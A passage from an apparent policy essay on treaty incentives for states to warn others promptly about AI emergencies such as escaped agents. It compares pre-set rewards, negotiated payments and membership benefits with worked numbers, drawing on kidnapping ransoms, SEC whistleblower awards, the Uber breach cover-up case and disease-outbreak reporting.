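Kidnappers won something in about one in ten of the American and British cases after 2001, and in fewer than one in four cases involving the paying countries, a smaller difference than the groups' names suggest. Most of the ten paying countries are also members of the European Union, so the results for those two groups do not confirm each other independently. The American figure for the earlier period also reflects concessions by other governments, and arms that the United States secretly sold to Iran to free hostages in Lebanon.

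Other studies conflict with the findings of Brandt and his co-authors. Jenkins describes a 2015 West Point study that found no strong sign that jihadist groups chose victims by nationality. Kidnappers often seized whoever was within reach, and may not have known a victim's nationality beforehand. A 2017 study by the think tank New America, covering 1,185 Western hostages, found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken. Jenkins adds that al Qaeda's kidnappers were active in former French North Africa, where Europeans were easier to find. *Negotiating with Terrorists* (2019), which covers 1,435 hostage events in 125 countries, found that the share of successful negotiations did affect later terrorism, but the relationship was not linear.

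The harm from refusing concessions is easier to see. In the West Point data, jihadist groups murdered 47 percent of their American hostages and 12 percent of those from other Western countries. Jenkins attributes part of this gap to the groups' hostility towards the United States. He concludes that there is stronger evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping than that refusing them deters it, and that catching the kidnappers seems to matter most.

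The evidence from kidnappings applies only partly to AI emergencies. A kidnapper can take another hostage, but a government cannot easily arrange another escape of AI agents, and few would want to. A government can, however, repeatedly refuse to release logs without payment. The kidnapping studies therefore give some support to the fear that paying one government will teach others to hold out, but they don't show how much more often this would happen. The remedy Jenkins finds most effective, destroying the groups responsible, is not available against a foreign government.

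Argentina's experience may be more relevant. When its government refused to give in to guerrillas in the 1970s, the guerrillas turned to companies, and their demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. If receiving states refused to pay for logs, a reporting state could offer them to the hospital's owner or its insurer instead. A ban on private payments might not prevent this, since Italy and Colombia temporarily outlawed ransoms with little apparent effect.

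Money may also matter less than it seems. *Four Myths About Ransoms* argues that terrorists usually make political demands first and ask for a ransom as a fallback. Similarly, a rule against cash payments would not discourage a reporting state that wants export controls lifted.

### Whistleblower awards in the United States

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, pays for information after receiving it, and people still come forward. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, a whistleblower whose original information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million can receive between 10 and 30 percent of the money collected. The SEC chooses the share afterwards, and its rules allow it to raise the share for important information and for help with the investigation, or lower it if the whistleblower took part in the wrongdoing or waited unreasonably long to report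 it.

This is a mixed case, because the law fixes the range before anyone reports and the SEC settles the amount once it knows what the information was worth. Whistleblowers cannot hold out for more than the maximum, and the SEC cannot offer less than the minimum to someone who has already told it everything. This largely avoids Arrow's paradox, since a whistleblower can hand over the information first and rely on the minimum. The SEC also has little reason to renege. Awards come from a fund that Congress created and that sanctions finance, so the SEC's own budget gains nothing from a refusal, and a whistleblower who is turned down can appeal to a court.

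Because the award is a percentage of the sanctions, an insider can expect a larger award by waiting while a fraud grows, and the cut for delay counters this incentive. Suppose that reporting at once leads to sanctions of 100 million dollars and an award of 30 million, while reporting a year later leads to sanctions of 150 million. The same 30 percent share would then bring 45 million, so the SEC would have to cut the share below 20 percent to make waiting a loss. If the sanctions more than tripled, even the legal minimum of 10 percent would pay more than prompt reporting. The risk that another insider reports first may then be a stronger reason to hurry than the cut.

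In September 2014 the SEC awarded more than 30 million dollars to a whistleblower living abroad, but reduced the share because it found the whistleblower's delay in reporting unreasonable. The cut was smaller than it might have been because part of the delay came before the programme existed. The award shows that waiting can reduce a payment, but not that the rule makes other people report sooner. To measure that, researchers would need to know when each insider first knew of the fraud, including those who never reported it. The SEC learns this date only from people who come forward, and they have a reason to claim they found out later than they did.

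A similar rule could work for warnings between states. A treaty could promise between 10 and 30 percent of the harm that a warning prevented, and a neutral panel could choose the share after the emergency. In the worked example, though, the prevented harm is 100, so the treaty would pay at most 30. That covers the cost of giving the warning but not the cost of detection, so the range would have to start at 70 percent. The panel would also have to estimate harm that never happened, whereas the SEC works from money it has collected.

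A whistleblower usually reports someone else's wrongdoing, while a government reports an emergency that began on its own territory, often in a company it is proud of. A closer parallel to the whistleblower is an engineer who tells that government about an escape the company has kept quiet. A domestic award could bring such reports sooner, and would make it harder for the government to claim that it had only just found out.

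### Uber's bug bounty and its payment to intruders

Paying after the danger is known can also be hard to distinguish from paying a ransom. Jenkins reports that in 1970, when guerrillas in Uruguay were holding the American official Dan Mitrione, the US government considered paying a ransom "thinly disguised as a reward for information". The guerrillas killed him before the government paid. Nearly fifty years later, the ride-hailing company Uber similarly disguised a ransom as a reward.

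Many companies run bug bounty programmes, inviting outside researchers to look for security flaws and paying those who report them. The Ninth Circuit's *United States of America v. Joseph Sullivan* (2025), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the western states, describes how Uber used its programme in 2016. That October, hackers got into Uber's private account on GitHub, a site where developers store code. They found access keys there and used them to download the names and driver's licence numbers of about 600,000 people. According to Courthouse News, they took data on 57 million users in all and demanded a ransom.

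Joseph Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, and a group of staff tracked down the hackers and had them sign a non-disclosure agreement. The agreement described the intrusion as research under the bug bounty programme and left out that the hackers had downloaded data. Uber paid them 100,000 dollars to sign it and promise to delete the data.

The payment did not follow Uber's terms. Courthouse News reported that, at the appeal hearing, the prosecutor said Sullivan had raised the maximum bounty tenfold, and one of the judges noted that the original terms had ruled out the use of such keys.

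| | Uber's bounty before the breach | The payment of 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest payment | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Information found with an Amazon access key | Not allowed | The means of the theft |
| When the two sides agreed on terms | Before any research | After the hackers had the data |
| What the money bought | Knowledge of a flaw | Deletion of the data, and silence |

The payment also hid the breach from people who should have known about it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, was already investigating Uber over a similar breach from 2014, and nobody at Uber told it about the new one. Sullivan approved statements to the FTC that Uber's stored data was encrypted, although the hackers had just taken unencrypted data. The breach stayed secret for over a year, until a new chief executive discovered the truth, dismissed Sullivan and made the breach public.

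One of the hackers pleaded guilty in 2019. A jury convicted Sullivan in 2022 of obstructing the FTC's investigation and concealing a felony. The Ninth Circuit upheld both convictions, and the Supreme Court declined to hear his case (*Order List*, 29 June 2026). The courts punished him for hiding a crime from the authorities and did not rule that paying the hackers was itself a crime.

Sullivan's lawyers argued that Uber could change its programme at any time, even retroactively. The Daily Journal's *9th Circuit panel skeptical of appeal by ex-Uber security chief and attorney* reports that they also said nobody had ever been prosecuted after a bug bounty agreement. The Ninth Circuit answered that legality depends on whether a person had permission at the time of access. If a company could give permission later, the judges warned, hackers could steal data, demand money for it, and insist that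 the company change its terms to protect them. If a company could withdraw permission later, honest researchers would stop taking part, because work that was legal when they did it might become a crime.

The same rule thus guards against both problems that make payment after the event difficult, by stopping an intruder from using a threat to get a reward and a company from turning on someone who relied on its promise. The judges did not decide whether a bounty programme can give legal permission in advance, though many researchers assume it can.

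### Whether the test works between governments

A reporting state rarely fits either role exactly. If its police find that a criminal group's AI agents have stolen passwords from a foreign hospital, the state resembles the researcher who finds a flaw, and it could reasonably be paid for the work. If the agents belong to one of the state's own laboratories, the laboratory is holding something its system stole. A government that asks for money before returning those passwords is closer to Uber's hackers, even if nobody intended the theft.

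The date of the terms is probably the easiest part of the test for governments to apply. Anyone can check whether a treaty promised 75 for a warning before the emergency began, without having to judge a minister's intentions. Receiving states could agree to treat only such promises as rewards and any other demand for money as pressure. But this would rule out all negotiated payments, including those for an honest and unusually valuable warning that no treaty had foreseen. An exception could let a neutral panel add a payment after the emergency if the reporting state had already sent everything it was asked for. The state would have to trust the panel to be fair, as whistleblowers trust the SEC.

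A ransom between governments would be much harder to expose than Uber's payment to its hackers. Uber admitted that it had a duty to tell the FTC about the breach, and prosecutors could use the company's emails and the testimony of one of the hackers. No court can demand a foreign ministry's emails, and the US-Chinese channel has no published duty to report. Two governments could call a ransom "technical cooperation", and others might never find out.

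Governments could make payments for warnings harder to hide by agreeing to register each one with an international body, along with the date they settled its terms. Governments that had not paid would have a reason to report violations, because each secret payment raises the price they are likely to face next. A government could still hide a payment, but it would have to break a written promise, and the officials involved would know that a successor might publish the records, as Uber's new chief executive did.

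## The two kinds of reward compared on one emergency

Whether governments need to restrict negotiated payments depends on how well committed benefits would work in their place. The worked example can be used to compare the two. The reporting state has already found the emergency. As before, a warning saves the receiving states 100 on day 0 and 10 less each day after that, and giving it costs the reporting state 20. If the two sides bargain, they agree after three days on the equal-split price of 45, and each ends up 25 ahead. The figures are illustrative, so the results that matter are those that hold when the figures change.

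### What the state does under each scheme

With no reward and no hope of one, the state would lose 20 by warning, so it stays silent.

Suppose a treaty offers 30 for a warning on day 0. Warning costs the state 20, so it would gain 10 by accepting. It expects to gain 25 from three days of talks, so it lets the offer lapse. The treaty fails to bring a prompt warning even though the reward is larger than the cost. If the receiving states raise the reward to 45, the state gains as much by warning at once as by bargaining, and any higher reward would make warning at once the better choice. They could instead rule out any later payment, and then any reward above 20 would be enough.

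A membership benefit works through the threat of losing it. Suppose the state receives model access worth 45 each year and forfeits that year's access if it bargains over a warning. If it warns for free, it keeps the access and bears a cost of 20, which leaves it with 25. If it bargains, it loses the access but gains 25 from the talks. A benefit worth less than 45 would therefore not stop it from bargaining.

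| Scheme | Day of warning | Reporting state | Receiving states |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward, now or later | Never | 0 | 0 |
| Negotiated payment | 3 | +25 | +25 |
| Pre-set reward of 30, later payment possible | 3 | +25 | +25 |
| Pre-set reward of 30, later payment ruled out | 0 | +10 | +70 |
| Pre-set reward of 45 | 0 | +25 | +55 |
| Membership benefit of 45, lost by bargaining | 0 | +25 | +55 |

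A government that could give a warning would seldom be sure whether the others would pay later. To get a prompt warning, the reward has to be 20 plus 25 times the chance it assigns to later payment. If it thinks that chance is one half, waiting is worth 12.5 to it, and a reward of 32.5 is enough. Receiving states find it hard to refuse payment while their hospitals are under attack, but even if others only half believe they will refuse, a smaller reward is enough to get a prompt warning.

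The offer also has to expire or shrink over time. If the 30 were still available on day 3, the state would risk nothing by asking for 45 first.

A state can also say nothing and hope that nobody traces the agents to it. Under a pre-set reward it has no reason to, since it earns nothing by staying silent. Under a membership scheme, a silent state saves the 20 and keeps the benefit unless others find out. If they find out half of the time, the state loses half of the benefit on average, so the benefit has to be worth at least 40 for warning to be worthwhile.

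Gramig and colleagues treat concealment on farms in much the same way. In their model, a farmer who reports an infected herd receives the full payment, and one whom government inspectors catch receives it minus a fine. Nobody can collect a fine from a government, but other governments can withdraw a benefit from it. Laxminarayan and Malani reach a similar conclusion about disease outbreaks. If a country that has already lost its trade faces further penalties, it will end its relations with the WHO, so the WHO must first give it a benefit it could lose.

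### Rewards for states that have not looked

A reward of 45 is enough to get a state to warn about an emergency it has already found, but a state that still has to look for emergencies needs at least 70. At 45, finding one is worth only 25 to the state, half the cost of detection.

A membership benefit of 45 does worse. If the receiving states punish only deliberate silence, a state that never finds the emergency keeps its 45, while one that finds and reports it is left with 25. Finding the emergency makes the state 20 worse off, so it would rather not look.

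They could instead withdraw the benefit whenever an unreported emergency comes to light, whether or not the government knew. A state that did not look would keep 22.5 on average, and looking would be worth 2.5. Laxminarayan and Malani find that such a penalty encourages countries to look for outbreaks. They add that punishing a country for something it did not know may seem unfair, which makes the penalty harder to carry out. Making the benefit depend on the monitoring itself would be simpler, because inspectors can check in a quiet year whether staff and logs exist.

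### What each scheme costs per year

With one emergency every ten years, the receiving states pay a pre-set reward of 45 once a decade and a membership benefit of 45 every year.

| Scheme | Average yearly cost | Average yearly harm avoided | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiated payment of 45 on day 3 | 4.5 | 7 | +2.5 |
| Pre-set reward of 45 | 4.5 | 10 | +5.5 |
| Pre-set reward of 30, later payment ruled out | 3 | 10 | +7 |
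| Membership benefit of 45 in cash | 45 | 10 | −35 |
| Membership benefit worth 45 that costs 4.5 to give | 4.5 | 10 | +5.5 |

With a pre-set reward, the receiving states pay 45, the same as they would after three days of talks, but they get the warning while it is worth 100 instead of 70. A cash membership benefit costs more than four times what the warnings save. It could pay for itself only if emergencies began in that state in at least 45 years out of 100, or if it also bought something else, such as inspections.

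The comparison changes if the benefit costs its giver much less than it is worth to the recipient, as may be true of model access. Running a model for someone else always takes computing power, but Dennis and colleagues noted in January 2025 that the cost was falling rapidly. If access costs the provider a tenth of what it is worth to the recipient, yearly access costs the same as the pre-set reward. A pre-set reward in the form of access would be cheaper still, though harder to justify after an escape. Model access and cloud computing also suit a scheme based on forfeiture because the provider can withdraw them at any time, whereas cash already paid and chips already delivered are much harder to take back.

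The receiving states could also exclude a state for longer. A state excluded for ten years because it bargained would lose 45, at 4.5 a year, if it valued later years as much as the present one. But during those ten years it would have no benefits left to lose, and on average it would have one more emergency. The threat would also work only if the state believed that the benefits would otherwise continue. Dennis and colleagues expect recipients to be sceptical of such promises, noting that only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the United Nations target for foreign aid in 2023.

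Governments cannot easily save money by giving less to the members least likely to have an emergency. Laxminarayan and Malani explain why, using the example of development aid that a country would lose if it hid an outbreak. A country with a low risk and little aid would have less reason to report, but its report would be worth just as much to everyone else. Ten members with cash benefits of 45 would therefore cost 450 a year, compared with an average of 45 a year for pre-set rewards.

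### Changing the figures

| Change to the example | Reward or membership benefit needed if the state could bargain instead | Pre-set reward needed if later payment is ruled out | Membership benefit needed to prevent concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 20 | 40 |
| Warning loses 5 a day | 52.5 | 20 | 40 |
| Warning loses 20 a day | 30 | 20 | 40 |
| Warning costs the state 5 | 37.5 | 5 | 10 |
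| Warning costs the state 40 | 55 | 40 | 80 |
| Others discover one concealed emergency in ten | 45 | 20 | 200 |

Faster harm lowers the reward needed, because three days of talks destroy more of what the two sides could share. If the warning lost about 27 a day, by day 3 it would be worth only the 20 it costs the state, and the state would gain nothing from talks. A slower emergency requires a larger reward, up to 60 if the warning keeps its full value. The state would also expect 60 if it thought the talks could end on day 0, but then nobody would lose anything by bargaining. A fixed price of 60 therefore works at any speed of harm, as long as the warning costs the state 20.

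Treaty drafters have to set the reward without knowing how much a state will lose by giving a warning. Gramig and colleagues set one fine for every farmer, large enough to persuade the farmer with the least reason to report. With rewards, the same approach means paying 55 to a state that would have accepted 37.5.

The chance of catching a silent state matters most for membership benefits. If it is below about 44 percent, concealment is harder to prevent than bargaining, and at 10 percent the benefit would have to be worth twice as much as the warning. A pre-set reward does not depend on catching silent states, but it can be smaller if the victims might find the evidence during the talks and leave the state with nothing to sell. With a 30 percent chance of this each day, the expected gain from three days of talks falls from 25 to about 9, and a reward of 30 is enough.

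Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, recommend that governments require companies, and enable citizens, to report incidents of harm caused by AI. They want this evidence mainly to build support for regulation. Such reporting would also make emergencies harder to hide, which would reduce the reward a state could hold out for under any scheme where other states could find out about the emergency themselves.

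In every row, ruling out later payment leaves the required reward the same or lower, and a membership benefit has to be at least as large as a pre-set reward. Unless emergencies are very frequent, a cash membership benefit is also the more expensive way to obtain warnings, because states collect it every year. The figure of 45 does not hold in every row, so a treaty that copied it would often pay too much or too little.

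### Combining the parts

Governments could combine schemes by making the alert an unpaid duty, sending help as soon as the alert arrives, paying fixed sums for technical detail, and protecting states that warn promptly from penalties.

In the example, the alert costs the state 5, the list of stolen passwords 3 and the fuller logs 12, for the usual total of 20. The agents have also entered the state's own networks, so foreign engineers' help in shutting them down is worth 15 to it. Sending the engineers costs 5. The treaty pays 15 for the list and 15 for the logs.

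| Part of the scheme | Due | Net value to reporting state | Cost to receiving states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert, unpaid | Day 0 | −5 | 0 |
| Engineers to help shut down the agents | Day 0 | +15 | 5 |
| List of stolen passwords | Day 1 | +12 | 15 |
| Fuller logs | Day 3 | +3 | 15 |
| Total | | +25 | 35 |

The state gains 25, as much as it would from three days of talks. The receiving states pay 35 instead of 45, but lose 7 because the list and the logs arrive after day 0. They gain 58 overall, compared with 55 under a single payment.

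Once the state has sent the alert, it could refuse the scheduled payments and try to bargain over the detail. After three days, bargaining would bring it 6.5, while the schedule brings it 15, so it has no reason to bargain. The payments for detail also give the state a reason to send the alert, provided the treaty pays them only to states that sent one on day 0.

The saving comes from the engineers, who are worth more to the reporting state than they cost. The best evidence is for help of this kind, from the meningitis study by Laxminarayan and colleagues. But if the agents were doing damage only abroad, the engineers would be worth nothing to the reporting state, the payments would have to total 45, and the receiving states would end up 48 ahead.

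A schedule can also discourage delay without proof of when the state first knew. Belgium and the Netherlands pay farmers nothing for animals that have died of a disease and only part of the value of sick ones, according to Gramig and colleagues, so a farmer who waits loses money as the disease advances. A treaty could likewise pay for each stolen password that still works when the list arrives. It would need to cap the payment, because the agents might steal new passwords faster than hospitals cancelled the old ones.

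Protection from penalties is the cheapest part of the scheme. Suppose other states would respond to a warning with restrictions that cost the reporting state 20, on top of the usual cost of 20. Lifting these restrictions for states that warn promptly reduces the reward needed from 55 to 45, and the membership benefit needed to prevent concealment from 80 to 40. Lifting them costs the receiving states nothing unless the restrictions were protecting them.

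Restrictions on states that stay silent can encourage reporting, and *Incentives for reporting infectious disease outbreaks* concludes that not all sanctions discourage it. If suspicion alone already gave the state an even chance of facing the restrictions, a warning would add only 10 to its expected losses instead of 20. Laxminarayan and Malani suggest that the WHO offer to confirm negative test results, so that refusing would look as suspicious as withholding logs. Laboratories could similarly invite inspectors to confirm that none of their agents were missing, although inspectors can confirm this only for agents in the laboratory's records.

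### False alarms

A treaty that paid 45 for every alert would give a state a net gain of 25 for passing on even a weak suspicion, since a warning costs it 20. Paying only for genuine alerts removes this incentive but also deters some useful warnings. The state bears the cost whether or not the danger is real, so it warns only if it thinks the chance of a real emergency is above 44 percent. The receiving states would want a warning at 20 percent, since a 20 percent chance of saving 100 is worth the 20 that the warning costs.

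The gap narrows if an early alert costs less to give. When it costs 5, a state that expects 45 for a genuine alert will send one if the chance that the emergency is real is at least about 11 percent. This is another reason to promise states that nobody will punish an honest mistake. Laxminarayan and Malani argue that better medical tests would make countries more willing to report what they find, because a false positive brings trade sanctions and help that a country does not need. Monitoring tools that often mistake ordinary software for escaped agents would similarly discourage states from reporting.

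Penalties for silence can also produce too many alerts. Takáts, in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, analysed the reports that banks send to governments about possible money laundering. Banks face fines for failing to report it, and when the fines are excessive they report transactions that are hardly suspicious, so more reports can carry less information. Under a membership scheme, a state with 45 at stake, an even chance of discovery and an alert that costs 5 would report any emergency it thought more than about 22 percent likely to be real. With 400 at stake, the threshold would fall to 2.5 percent, and only one in forty alerts at that threshold would be real. Raising the benefit to make up for a low chance of discovery would therefore bring more false alarms along with more real warnings.

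Evidence from Italy suggests that stricter oversight does not always have this effect. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compares banks before and after on-site inspections, using data from the Bank of Italy and the country's anti-money-laundering authority. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authority followed up with an intervention, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. An inspector can see which reports a bank should have sent, whereas a fine for missed cases gives the bank a reason to send everything. Inspections in ordinary times might improve alerts about AI in the same way, although banks file reports routinely and a government might send only a few alerts in a decade.

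The combined scheme avoids much of the problem because it pays the state only for a list or log that engineers can check, not for the alert itself. A government might still raise a false alarm for political reasons, such as making a rival's company look careless.

### States that want nothing on offer

Laxminarayan and Malani note that medical help is a weaker incentive for a country that has its own medical resources. Engineers or model access would likewise be a weaker incentive for a state whose companies lead the field. If such a state valued foreign model access at a fifth of what it cost to provide, giving it a benefit it valued at 45 would cost 225, more than twice what the warning saves. Money would lose less of its value, but a government might be embarrassed to accept payment for news of its own company's failure.

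Scholefield and colleagues similarly expect that, in AI treaties generally, shared AI resources would attract mainly states that are not at the forefront of development. They also describe a proposal by the political scientist Robert Trager and others, in which an international body would certify states that meet safety standards, and certified states would restrict trade in AI products with the rest. Even a rich state wants market access, but withdrawing it would also hurt the states that withdraw it, so they might hesitate to do so over a single late warning.

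Penalties may influence rich states more than gifts do. In Laxminarayan and Malani's analysis, a penalty works only if the country is wealthy enough to suffer from it. A rich state that depends on exports would have more reason to value a promise of no restrictions after a prompt warning.

The benefit that suits two leading powers best may be each other's warnings. If an emergency threatening the United States begins in China in one year out of ten, and China warns at once and for free, those warnings are worth 10 a year to the United States. If American officials expected to lose them for at least four and a half years after bargaining over a warning of their own, they would have at least 45 at stake and would do better to warn for free. The same holds for China if emergencies that threaten it are as likely to begin in the United States. However, to carry out the threat of withholding warnings,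 China would have to leave American hospitals unwarned, and American officials might doubt that it would.

### Rewards that add to the danger

Computing power and model access can also help a recipient build or run dangerous systems. Suppose a reward of computing power raised the recipient's yearly chance of an emergency from 10 to 15 percent, and an emergency did 200 units of harm even after a prompt warning. The extra emergencies would do an average of 10 units of harm a year, as much as prompt warnings prevent.

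Dennis and colleagues describe ways to reduce this danger. Cloud providers could classify their customers' computing workloads to check that nobody uses donated capacity to train a high-risk model. Developers could give access through an interface that limits how far users can change a model, instead of handing over its weights. Money is harder to control because a government can spend it on chips.

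They also warn that powerful states could use shared benefits to pressure weaker ones. A small country whose hospitals relied on donated model access could hardly resist if the donor threatened to cut it off over an unrelated dispute. This would be hold-up by the provider of the benefit, exploiting the country's dependence. A treaty could limit this by listing the breaches that lead to forfeiture and leaving the decision to a neutral panel, although the donor would still control the computers.
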